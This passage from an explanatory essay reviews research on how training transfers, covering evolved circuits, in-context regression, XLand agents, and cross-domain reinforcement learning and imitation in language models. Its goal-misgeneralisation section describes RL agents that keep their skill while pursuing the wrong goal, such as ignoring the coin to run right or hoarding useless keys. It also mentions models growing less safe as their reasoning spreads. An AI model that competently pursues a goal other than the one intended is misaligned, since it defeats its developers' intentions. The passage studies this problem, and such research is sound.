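Some populations evolved towards this goal throughout. In simulations lasting 100,000 generations, others got a different goal every 20 generations, such as "(x equals y) OR (w differs from z)". All these goals had the same structure, with one test on x and y, another on w and z, and a rule for combining the results. The team also evolved RNA molecules towards folding into a shape with several separate loops.

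The populations with changing goals evolved to switch between them quickly, often meeting an earlier goal again within one generation through one or two mutations. Populations that had evolved towards a fixed goal took about a dozen times as many generations to reach the same goals.

That result shows memory of old goals. To test transfer, Parter and colleagues introduced new goals. They mixed equal numbers from the two kinds of population and let them compete, so each kind should win half the contests if neither had an advantage. When the new goal combined familiar parts in a new way, descendants of the populations with changing goals won about 75% of the contests between circuits and 68% of those between RNA molecules. When one part of the goal was completely new, they won about 70% of the circuit contests but had no significant advantage in the RNA contests. When the goal was a random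 function of the circuits' four inputs, each kind won about half the contests.

The circuits' structure explains why new goals had to share parts with old ones. Under changing goals, circuits evolved one group of gates for x and y and another for w and z, so a mutation could alter one test while leaving the other almost unchanged. This is useful if the next goal divides in the same way, but a random function usually doesn't. Changing goals during evolution also helped only if the goals had something in common. When the team switched between randomly chosen goals, the populations typically evolved no circuit that could adapt quickly to both. The description-length argument for general reasoning also assumes that tasks share structure.

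The adaptable circuits usually contained more gates than their current goal required. When the team fixed the goal and slightly penalised large circuits, the populations lost much of their adaptability within a few tens of generations. *How evolution learns to generalise*, a later simulation study, found that how fast environments change also matters, and that some random noise in the environment can help.

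These results all concern how fast a population adapts to a new goal through further evolution. They support the prediction that varied practice speeds up later learning, but they don't show success on a new task without practice on it.

### How many tasks it takes to stop memorising

Parter and colleagues used only a few goals at a time. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of training tasks from a handful to about a million. They trained small transformers on linear regression, where each task has eight hidden numbers, w₁ to w₈, and each example follows the rule:

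output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

The model receives a prompt with up to 16 examples from one task and has to predict each output from the examples before it. Its weights stay fixed while it reads, so it has to work out the task's hidden numbers from the prompt. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. During training, the model saw a limited set of tasks, with unlimited fresh examples of each. Raventós and colleagues then tested it on tasks whose hidden numbers it had never encountered.

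A model could approach this in two ways. The first is to assume that the hidden numbers must match one of the training tasks. The best method of this kind, the *discrete minimum mean squared error estimator*, takes an average of all the training tasks and gives more weight to those that fit the examples well:

weight of a task ∝ exp(−sum of its squared errors on the examples ÷ 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25. The second approach is *ridge regression*, which assumes that the hidden numbers could be anything, though values near zero are more likely:

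estimate of w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X contains the inputs seen so far, y contains the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The first method is the best possible on the training tasks, and ridge regression is the best possible on new tasks.

In a made-up example with one hidden number per task, the only training tasks have hidden numbers of 0.5 and 2, and the new task has a hidden number of 1. The prompt contains two examples, in which an input of 1 gives 1 and an input of 2 gives 2. On these, the training task with 0.5 has a total squared error of 1.25 and the one with 2 has a total of 5, so the first method gives nearly all the weight to 0.5 and estimates 0.50. Ridge regression gives 5 ÷ 5.25, or 0.95. Further examples would bring ridge regression closer to 1, while the first method would stay at 0.5. If the hidden number were 0.5 instead, the first method would find it almost exactly, and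 ridge regression would give 0.48.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first method, doing very well on tasks from training and poorly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. With 32,768 tasks, it did as well as ridge regression on new tasks, even those halfway between two training tasks.

Raventós and colleagues place the threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks because the effect of extra training reverses there. Below the threshold, training on more examples of the same tasks eventually made the model rely more on its memory of them. Above it, the extra examples brought the model closer to ridge regression, which improved its performance on new tasks. Training for longer could therefore improve transfer or damage it, depending on how varied the tasks are.

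The training did not reward this switch. The first method always scores best on the training tasks, so a model that uses ridge regression scores lower in training. Description length may explain the switch, because a list of 32,768 tasks contains 262,144 hidden numbers, while the formula for ridge regression stays the same length however many tasks there are. Raventós and colleagues similarly suspect that something in how networks learn steers them away from the list. In their tests, a standard penalty on large internal numbers lowered the threshold, though it also made the model less accurate. The models above the threshold don't seem to have just needed more time to memorise the tasks, because training a smaller transformer for four times as long did not move its threshold.

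That smaller transformer needed only 2,048 to 4,096 tasks. Larger models may therefore need more variety before they generalise, perhaps because they can memorise more, but widening the larger transformer made no difference. The threshold rose slowly as tasks became more complicated, from roughly 16,000 tasks with eight hidden numbers to 33,000 with 16 and 66,000 with 32, even though the range of possible tasks grows exponentially. The model therefore can't have succeeded just by seeing a training task close to every possible new one. Even the largest of these thresholds is about half the 130,000 tasks that Baxter's bound requires in its easiest case.

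The new tasks differ from the training tasks only in their hidden numbers, which come from the same probability distribution. Every task is still linear, with the same number of inputs and the same amount of noise. When the team used a different distribution for the training tasks, the transformer learned the best method for that distribution instead. It had learned how its tasks were generated, which gives no reason to expect it to handle nonlinear tasks. In the terms used for language models, success on such similar tasks is near transfer. Developers also can't apply the threshold directly to a language model, because it's unclear how to count the separate tasks in a large body of text.

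### Agents in unfamiliar games

A game-playing agent gives transfer a broader test because it has to navigate and deal with other players. DeepMind (2021) wanted to overcome the limits of its earlier system AlphaZero, which had to train separately for each game. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting agent, which trained in a simulated three-dimensional world called XLand. A program generates XLand's landscapes and games. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or to stay out of an opponent's sight.

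Stooke and colleagues trained the agent on about 700,000 games, then tested it on 11,746 automatically generated tasks held out of training and on 42 hand-designed tasks. It earned some reward on 95% of the generated tasks, and the rest were impossible even for a human. But this is an easy standard to meet, because each task lasts 900 time steps and reward on a single step counts. The hand-designed tasks are more informative. The agent averaged 585 points on them out of a maximum of 900, which is at least 65% of what a perfect player could get.

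The hand-designed tasks included versions of capture the flag and hide-and-seek, neither of which had appeared in training. In another task, the agent had to reach an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, which had never come up in training either. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, used a gadget to freeze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may just throw things when it doesn't know what to do. Even so, trying things until something works is a general method, and it solved a new problem here.

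The agent also failed at some tasks. It walked into pits with no way out, which its training had never included, and got stuck. It could sometimes build one ramp but not several in a row. It also failed to lead another player, programmed to follow it, to a particular floor, but about 30 minutes of extra training fixed this last problem. Across a selection of the hand-designed tasks, the same amount of extra training raised the agent's average score from 39% to 77% of the maximum, while new agents trained for only those 30 minutes reached 9%. As with the circuits, varied training gave the agent a large head start in learning something new.

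DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team extended XLand in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Its agent, AdA, had to discover hidden rules. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. AdA had several attempts at each task and could remember the earlier ones, but its internal numbers did not change between attempts. It was therefore practising learning a new task from experience, much as the transformer had to learn from the examples in its prompt.

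AdA trained with a pool of 25 billion tasks, made by combining 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 games. Given extra attempts, it improved on more than 80% of 1,000 generated tasks kept out of training. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved with practice about as fast as human players, though the humans reported a lag in the controls that may have lowered their scores. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which almost never happens in XLand.

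The team also trained agents on a smaller pool of 200 million tasks. Agents trained on the larger pool did better, especially on the tasks where agents scored lowest, and a larger model benefited more. Each of these comparisons used a single training run, though the team reports that repeated runs of AdA gave similar results.

A large pool of tasks did not help much if the agent practised on them at random, because most were too hard or too easy to teach it anything. Both projects therefore kept choosing tasks to suit the agent's current ability. When Stooke and colleagues removed this selection from an already simplified version of their training, the agent's score on its weaker tasks fell by about 65%.

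Both agents generalised widely within XLand, where the controls, the basic physics and the kinds of object stay the same. Although training covered billions of combinations of familiar parts, the agents had most trouble with things it had left out or rarely included, such as inescapable pits and using one object to move another. The tests did not measure whether skill in XLand helps with anything outside it. *Kinetix* (2024) takes a similar open-ended approach to training agents on physics-based control tasks.

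### A skilled agent that ignores the coin

The agents in XLand received a description of their goal with every task. In most reinforcement learning, an agent has to learn the goal from its rewards, and it can learn the wrong one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward.

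During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The rest of the level varied a great deal. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 generated levels. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

"Move right" describes what the agent had learned better than "go to the wall" does. The team tested this by making the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

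The CoinRun agent's behaviour could be a habit rather than a goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by comparing how likely an agent's path would be if it were pursuing a goal with how likely it would be if it were following a fixed rule. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability above 99.9% that a path to the goal's former location came from a goal-seeking agent. The probability was about 7% for an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so describing the CoinRun agent as having a goal is an interpretation of its behaviour.

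The training method also used a second network, the *critic*, to predict how much reward would follow from each situation. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. This counts somewhat against Beren Millidge's argument that judging an outcome generalises better than achieving it, since the critic and the agent each learned a different wrong thing. But Millidge's argument relies on the knowledge of human values that a language model gets from text, which this critic lacked.

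Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent miss it much less often, and more random placement helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread across only the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it.

The type of variety therefore mattered more than the amount. Thousands of arrangements of enemies and obstacles could not teach the agent to pursue the coin rather than go right, because both earned the same reward in every arrangement. Training could favour the coin only on levels that separated the two goals, just as the software assistant in the earlier example needed tasks that separated truth from approval.

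Agents need more of this variety for some tasks than for others. In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

An agent can also learn a wrong goal that doesn't perfectly match the reward. In a third game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues compare such goals to the human desire for rich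 food.

These experiments show that an agent's skill can transfer to new situations when its goal does not, but not that goals are naturally harder to transfer. The training levels varied the obstacles and kept the coin in one place, so the agent learned to handle new obstacles but not new coin positions. An agent trained with a moving coin and fixed obstacles might well learn to seek the coin wherever it is but fail to get past new obstacles. Langosco and colleagues note that, without enough variety, agents tend to memorise sequences of moves that fail when anything changes. The two failures can have very different consequences, because an agent that loses its skill mostly just has accidents, while one that keeps it can pursue the wrong goal effectively.

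The CoinRun agent had also stopped learning before the test, so its behavior can't settle Yudkowsky's claim that the world keeps correcting a system's skills but not its goals. *CoinRun* comes closer to testing this by letting another agent continue to learn in levels where the coin had moved, without any information about rewards there. This agent did go for the coin, but its training algorithm was built to extend a goal to new situations. The result shows that a system can correct its goal without new rewards if its designers plan for this, though ordinary training might not have the same effect.

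## Language models trained in some domains and tested in others

Researchers usually measure transfer in language models by training a pre-trained model further in one domain and comparing its scores in other domains before and after this training. The training domain is most often mathematics, because developers rely heavily on it.

### Training on mathematics alone

Huan and colleagues collected 47,000 mathematics problems and used them to train copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained one copy with reinforcement learning for 140 steps. They trained another with supervised fine-tuning to imitate long worked solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, after removing solutions with a wrong final answer.

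| Test (% correct) | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Health-care exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |

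Compared with the untouched base model, the copy trained by reinforcement learning gained an average of 9.5 points on tests of science, programming and health care and 26.2 points in mathematics, a transfer ratio of 0.36. The copy trained by imitation gained an average of only 0.9 points on the same three tests and 22.1 in mathematics, a ratio of 0.04. It also became much worse at following instructions.

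These ratios leave out ACPBench, the planning test on which every training method produced a similarly large gain. The table omits two other tests, including HaluEval, which measures whether models can tell facts from invented claims. The copy trained by imitation scored 2.3% on HaluEval and the base model scored 35.7%. Guessing would get about half of the questions right, so these low scores are probably due to answers that the scoring program could not read.

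The ratio of 0.36 would probably be lower with a chat-trained model as the control. The gains were 15.1 points in science and 10.9 in programming, but only 2.6 on the health-care exams, which cover subjects such as nursing and pharmacology. This fits the idea that methods transfer and knowledge doesn't, though a single test of each subject is weak evidence.

The team also surveyed more than 20 publicly available models and reported detailed results for 15 of them. All nine models trained by imitation got worse at tasks that need little reasoning, but only one of the six trained by reinforcement learning did. The two methods differed less on other kinds of reasoning, where eight of the nine models trained by imitation improved. SimpleRL-7B, a reinforcement-learning model, had a Transferability Index of 10.0 on those other kinds of reasoning, lower than any of those eight.

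The survey is weaker evidence than the experiment because its models had different starting points. Seven of the nine imitators began as models that could already follow instructions, while all six of the others began as base models. Most of the imitators therefore had more to lose and less to gain than the others.

### Learning from its own answers

Reinforcement learning differs from ordinary imitation in that it uses rewards and trains a model on the model's own output. Developers can separate these two features, for example by having a model write many solutions and then training it to imitate the correct ones. In a revised version of their paper, Huan and colleagues conclude that training on the model's own output, called on-policy training, is the main reason for the transfer, whether the training signal comes from reinforcement learning or supervised learning.

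A plausible explanation is that a model's own solutions consist of words it was already likely to produce, so making them slightly more probable takes only a small change to the model. Solutions from another source contain many words the model would rarely produce, and learning to produce them takes larger changes, which can also affect unrelated tasks such as writing an email.

Huan and colleagues measured these changes using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the next word:

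divergence = sum over possible words of (new probability × ln(new probability ÷ old probability))

If the base model gives each of two words a probability of 50% and training shifts this to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.02. A shift to 90% and 10% gives a divergence of 0.37. On instruction-following prompts, the team measured 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after imitation of solutions written without lengthy reasoning. On mathematics problems, the figures were 0.084 and 0.372. Reinforcement learning on mathematics therefore barely changed how the model handled ordinary instructions.

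One of those instructions was to write an email telling a boss that the sender was quitting, with the title in double angle brackets. The reply from the model trained with reinforcement learning contained 14 words or pieces of words that ranked differently in the base model's predictions. The reply from the model trained to imitate long solutions contained 158, and many of them, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", belonged to a style of reasoning that a resignation letter doesn't need. This habit had transferred from mathematics to a task where it did harm.

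These measurements alone don't show that the large changes caused the poor transfer. The original experiment also used a *learning rate*, which sets the size of each adjustment, that was fifty times as high for imitation as for reinforcement learning. Different learning rates are normal for the two methods, but they make it harder to attribute the result to the source of the solutions.

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, found a more extreme case of damage from imitation. They made false mathematical statements by removing conditions from true ones. For example, "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" becomes false without the words "greater than 2", and the counterexample is 2. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to find such counterexamples, first by imitating 1,000 of them and then by reinforcement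 learning on 3,506 other false statements.

Before training, the model found a valid counterexample to 30% of new false statements. Imitation raised this to 35%, which could be chance, and reinforcement learning raised it to 50%. The team then tested models on 347 true theorems, using the same style of prompt. The original model recognised 27% of them as true, and the model trained by imitation recognised none. It had learned to produce something that looked like a counterexample whether or not one existed.

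Reinforcement learning that rewarded only successful counterexamples raised this recognition to 65%, even though every statement in the training was false. A reward that gave partial credit for meeting some of the conditions and penalised giving up raised it to only 34%. The two rewards produced equally good counterexamples, so testing only the trained skill would not have revealed the difference.

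But the test contained only true theorems, so a model that had just become more likely to answer "true" would also have scored well. Zouak and colleagues attribute the difference between the rewards to the partial credit, which could teach a model to give a nearly valid counterexample rather than none.

### When imitation transfers

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) summed up the contrast between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) in their title, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They used two environments and changed a rule in each between training and testing. The first is a card game in which a model has to use arithmetic to make 24 from the values of four cards. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Given a king, a seven, a three and an ace, for example, a model can use 10 + 7 × (3 − 1) under the training rule but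 needs something like 13 + 7 + 3 + 1 under the test rule.

The other environment is a navigation task in which a model follows directions through city streets. It learns to act by compass directions such as "north" and then has to use relative ones such as "left". The team also changed how things looked, for example by testing navigation in other cities. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the changed rules in both environments, while imitation made it worse. A short period of imitation beforehand still made reinforcement learning work better, because it taught the model to give answers in a consistent format.

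Changing a card's value is a small step compared with moving from algebra to contract law. In Chollet's terms, both tests measure something close to local generalisation. They show that a model trained by imitation can fail after even a slight change, but they provide little evidence of how broadly reinforcement learning generalises.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) disputes the slogan, finding that models trained to imitate long reasoning often get worse in other domains at first, then recover and end up better than they began. Researchers who stop training early can therefore mistake a temporary dip for a permanent failure. Huan and colleagues trained their imitation model on only one and a half passes through its examples, so they may have stopped during such a dip, but only a longer run of the same experiment would settle that.

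The paper names two other conditions for transfer. First, the solutions used for training must be good. Poor ones hurt performance across many domains, while long solutions with checked answers consistently improve it. Second, the model must be strong enough to learn the method in a solution and not just its style. Stronger models trained on a simple arithmetic game learned general procedures such as *backtracking*, which means abandoning a failed approach and returning to an earlier step, while weaker models learned to write at length.

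*Where and What to Reward?* reports a case in which imitation training made a small model worse. After three passes through 5,000 mathematics examples, a version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 65.8% on MATH500, a mathematics test, down from 71.6%. Its score on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 43.4% to 10.1%. That is well below what guessing would achieve, so many of its answers probably didn't include a readable choice. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, since the model got worse even at mathematics, the subject it was trained on. Better explanations would be that the model was too weak to learn from the examples or that training stopped too early.

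These results suggest that imitation can transfer, but that on-policy training is less likely to go wrong because it changes the model less. That is a considerable advantage for developers who want one model to do many jobs. It doesn't mean that the model learns anything deeper from its own solutions than from someone else's.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* also reports that the models became less safe as their reasoning improved across domains. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this pattern, in which abilities spread while values from earlier training weaken. But the imitation data was meant to teach reasoning, and long training on any data may weaken what a model learned earlier if the training doesn't revisit it.

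### Which domains help which

Transfer can also be tested from domains other than mathematics. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables. The logic problems include puzzles that involve working out from clues who lives in which house. The simulation problems involve predicting what a computer program will do without running it, and the table problems ask questions about rows and columns of data.

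The team found that models improved in mathematics, programming and science after reinforcement learning in other domains. Logic, simulation and tables generally needed training of their own for a substantial gain. The paper connects this to pre-training, in which models see a great deal of mathematics, code and science but much less of the other three. If that is right, training in one domain may help another mainly when the model has already studied the second. (Whether such a gain counts as a new ability is a separate question.)

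In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the same six domains as sources of transfer. They trained a model on 1,000 questions from a single domain, going through the questions twice, and measured how its performance changed in all six. Training on tables improved performance on simulation by 14.6 percentage points, while the same amount of training on mathematics improved it by 5.0. Overall, tables were among the best sources of transfer and mathematics was the worst.

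The two studies are compatible, because training on other domains can easily improve mathematics even if training on mathematics does little to improve those domains. The 14.6-point gain qualifies the claim that simulation needs its own data, since training on tables may be enough if the two share some skill, such as keeping track of many values at once. The result is awkward for developers because mathematics and code are the domains they have used most.

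Yang and colleagues also studied transfer during training. Each training step follows a *gradient*, a list of numbers that shows how the error in a domain changes as each of the model's parameters changes. For a small step on domain A, the effect on domain B is roughly:

change in B's error ≈ −step size × (A's gradient · B's gradient)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If a model had only two parameters, with gradients of (3, 1) for tables and (2, −1) for simulation, the product would be 5, so a step on tables would reduce the error in simulation. If the gradient for mathematics were (−1, 1), its product with simulation would be −3, so a step on mathematics would increase the error in simulation.

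In the real models, the gradients for tables pointed in a similar direction to those for simulation, science and logic. The gradients for mathematics and programming were weakly aligned with those for every other domain, often pointed slightly against them, and were least aligned with each other. Yang and colleagues suggest that base models have already been trained so much on these two subjects that further training only refines specialised skills.

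The team used these measurements to choose what a model should practise next. The method favours domains whose gradients align with those of the other domains, and gives some weight to how much the model is learning from each.

| Training method | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.8 | 22.2 |
| Domains chosen at random | 31.8 | 29.2 |
| Mathematics first, then the rest | 32.0 | 29.7 |
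| Domains where the model is learning most | 32.1 | 28.5 |
| Also favouring domains that help the others | 33.9 | 31.3 |

The figures are average scores over the six domains. Most of the improvement comes from training on all six, and clever selection scores about two points higher than random selection. This advantage is fairly reliable, since each figure averages three training runs and the two models come from different families, but its small size suggests that covering the domains matters more than finding the best order.

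Training on a random mix of all six domains also beat training on any single domain, even when the test was in that domain. Each domain supplied 1,000 questions, so a model trained on all six had the same table questions as one trained only on tables, plus 5,000 others. Some of the benefit may come from having six times as much training, though, because no single-domain model was trained for as long.

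The team also tried a mixture of the same total size, cutting the table and simulation questions to 500 each and raising mathematics and science to 1,500. With random selection, Qwen3-1.7B's average score on the table tests fell from 34.8 to 32.2. Its average on the simulation tests rose from 25.9 to 28.1, even though it had half as much simulation practice. Results varied a good deal between runs, so the rise may be luck, but it suggests that simulation performance depends less on simulation data than Cheng and colleagues' finding implies.

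Training in a domain can also fail to improve performance on tasks in that domain. Random practice across all the domains raised Qwen3-1.7B from 1.1% to 24.9% on house puzzles, but only from 0.1% to 1.0% on ARC-AGI, a test of visual patterns in grids that also belongs to the logic domain. The team had to use a version of Llama that could already follow instructions, because the base version never produced a correct answer in several domains, so reinforcement learning had no correct answers to reinforce.

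### More environments or more examples

The bet depends on building thousands of varied environments, which would take people a very long time. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write them instead. They gave it about 100 topics, such as "scheduling" and "shortest paths", and asked for eight environments on each. Each environment was a short program that could produce any number of puzzles at several levels of difficulty and check the answers. In one, the solver has to find the path with the lowest total across a grid of numbers, moving only right or down.

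A language model then reviewed the programs, and the team kept only those whose supposedly harder puzzles were in fact harder. This left 418 environments. He and colleagues used 16,000 puzzles from them to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions.

| Test (% correct) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Big-Bench Hard (23 kinds of reasoning task) | 65.9 | 75.2 |
| Big-Bench Extra Hard (harder versions) | 11.2 | 14.3 |
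| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.8 | 14.0 |

Puzzles therefore helped with mathematics, although the team supplied no ordinary mathematics problems. The topics did include number theory and mathematical operations. The relative rise of 27% on Big-Bench Extra Hard makes the score look more impressive than it is, since always giving the most common answer to each kind of task would score 13.1%.

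The gain on Big-Bench Hard also shrinks, from 9.3 points to 2.8, when the prompt includes three worked examples. The original model then scores 70.4% and the trained one 73.2%. So a few examples could also supply much of what training added.

To separate variety from quantity, the team kept the total at about 16,000 puzzles and changed the number of environments they came from:

| Environments | Puzzles from each | Score on Big-Bench Hard |
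|---|---|---|
| 25 | 640 | 71.20 |
| 100 | 160 | 69.85 |
| 400 | 40 | 75.19 |

He and colleagues conclude that a large collection of tasks is crucial. The most varied mixture produced the best result, and the number of puzzles cannot explain it. But 25 environments produced more than half of the full gain, and 100 did worse than 25, so the scores do not rise steadily with variety. He and colleagues report only one result for each mixture, so some of these differences could be due to which environments they happened to draw.

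Raventós and colleagues found that small transformers switched to a general method once the number of training tasks passed a threshold. Three data points are too few to reveal a threshold here. A language model has also already learned many general methods before this training starts, so it may need variety for other reasons.

One such reason is that the topics were drawn from the test, so 400 environments would cover more of the test's topics than 25. To choose topics, the team showed a language model one problem from each part of Big-Bench Hard and asked for keywords. The keywords were only a word or two long, so they gave away no answers, and He and colleagues say that the choice of source is not essential. The improvement on Big-Bench Hard may therefore be transfer to tasks more similar to the training than they seem, and a test chosen after the environments were finished would be more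 convincing.

Having many environments also helped much less when the rewards were unreliable. When the team checked answers against the language model's own solutions instead of with programs, the score on Big-Bench Hard was 68.8% rather than 75.2%, probably because the model sometimes made mistakes on its own puzzles.

### From checkable answers to open-ended ones

A program can check answers in mathematics, code and puzzles, but it cannot check much of the work people want from AI. Amodei's claim that gains carry over to such work therefore needs to be tested separately. Comparing ordinary training methods cannot test this claim, because reinforcement learning on mathematics and reinforcement learning from human feedback differ in both their prompts and their rewards.

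*Where and What to Reward?* separates the effect of the training domain from the effect of the type of reward. Each of its main runs trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from a mixture of subjects (mostly science and engineering), or ordinary chat. The reward came either from a check against a known answer or from a *preference model*, which was trained on human judgements and was not given the right answer. Chat prompts had no known answers, so only the preference model could score them.

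| Prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Preference model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Mixed subjects | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mixed subjects | Preference model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
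| Chat | Preference model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The two chat tests measure how often a language model judge prefers the trained model's replies to those of another system. Training on mathematics with an answer check raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 25.6 points, which is 45% of the 56.9-point gain from training on chat itself. On Arena-Hard, it produced 71% of the gain from training on chat.

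Transfer from chat to mathematics was stronger than the reverse. On MATH500, chat training produced 93% of the gain that mathematics training did. The share was smaller on the harder AIME problems, where chat training raised scores by 4.0 points and mathematics training by 6.6. The two raised programming scores by almost exactly the same amount, though neither set of prompts was meant to teach programming.

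Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks therefore helps with open-ended conversation, but it levels off well below what direct training achieves. More checkable data did not remove the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, trained on 46 times as many mixed-subject questions, scored only 30.3 and 65.0 on the two chat tests.

The gap depends on the prompts as well as the reward. Switching from an answer check to the preference model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 with mathematics prompts and 12.7 points with prompts on mixed subjects. This is likely because a preference model can teach good writing only when answers to the prompts can vary in ways a reader cares about. Two correct solutions to a competition problem differ very little in those ways, while two explanations of an economic idea can differ a great deal.

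The low starting scores may exaggerate the transfer from mathematics. A base model hasn't learned to hold a conversation, so its score of 4.3% on AlpacaEval 2 could rise through simple improvements, such as answering the question and then stopping, which almost any reinforcement learning might teach. On MATH500, however, better formatting was not the main cause of the improvement. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to between 19.6% and 21.6% in the four runs studied, while correct solutions in an unreadable format made up only 1.8% before training.

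The preference model may explain the transfer from chat to mathematics. It had 8 billion parameters, twice as many as the model in training, and the paper suggests that it may have recognised correct reasoning. If so, its rewards carried some information about correctness even though nobody supplied answers. However, smaller preference models, including one with 3 billion parameters, produced similar mathematics scores.

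The chat tests also favour training on preferences, because both the judge and the preference model respond to what makes a reply appealing. Longer replies could raise scores, for example, but preference training still beat mathematics training by 77.0 to 62.8 on Arena-Hard after an adjustment for length and formatting. Writing a pleasing reply to a chat prompt is also very different from planning a mission to Mars, and the experiment gives little information about work whose quality takes years to emerge.

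Developers can combine the two kinds of training. When half the prompts were mathematics, graded by an answer check, and half were chat, graded by the preference model, the model scored 81.0% on MATH500 and 76.3% on Arena-Hard. The MATH500 score is slightly higher than with mathematics training alone, and the Arena-Hard score is close to that of chat training alone. The model scored 46.5% on AlpacaEval 2, so the mixture still lost some conversational quality. These results are encouraging for combined training, but they weaken the case for relying on checkable tasks alone.

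### Small models, short training and familiar subjects

Most of these experiments briefly trained models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In Yang and colleagues' comparison of single domains, a model went through 1,000 questions twice, making four attempts at each question each time, for a total of 8,000 attempts. Each main run in *Where and What to Reward?* involved about 61,000 attempts. By comparison, DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million.

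Longer training could increase or reduce transfer. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found that transfer sometimes appears late, and larger models may be better at learning a method from their examples. But Raventós and colleagues found that extra training on too few tasks made small transformers rely more on memory. In *Where and What to Reward?*, 1,000 prompts produced most of the gain on checkable tasks, which suggests that adding more prompts of the same kind would bring little further transfer.

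The models had also already encountered the tested subjects in pre-training. Nearly all of these experiments use Qwen models, which were trained especially heavily on mathematics and code. Their scores in those subjects may therefore improve after almost any further training, and models with different pre-training could give quite different results.

Whether training on varied tasks produces general reasoning matters most for work that hardly appears in any text, such as a particular company's unwritten procedures. The closest evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, and it is not encouraging, because the domains least familiar from pre-training gained least from practice in other domains. If the same holds for much larger models, uneven progress at the frontier would not be surprising. A direct test would need a subject the models had never read about. One group of models would practise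 many other tasks and a control group would practise none, and then both groups would get the same few examples of the new subject to learn from.

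## Whether training adds reasoning ability or draws out what was there

Reinforcement learning may raise a model's score by teaching it a new ability or only by drawing out one it already had. If it only draws out existing abilities, practice on mathematics can help with contract law only as far as pre-training has already supplied the skills that contract law needs, even if developers build thousands more training environments.

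### Many attempts at the same problem

Researchers try to separate the two by giving a model many attempts at each problem. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

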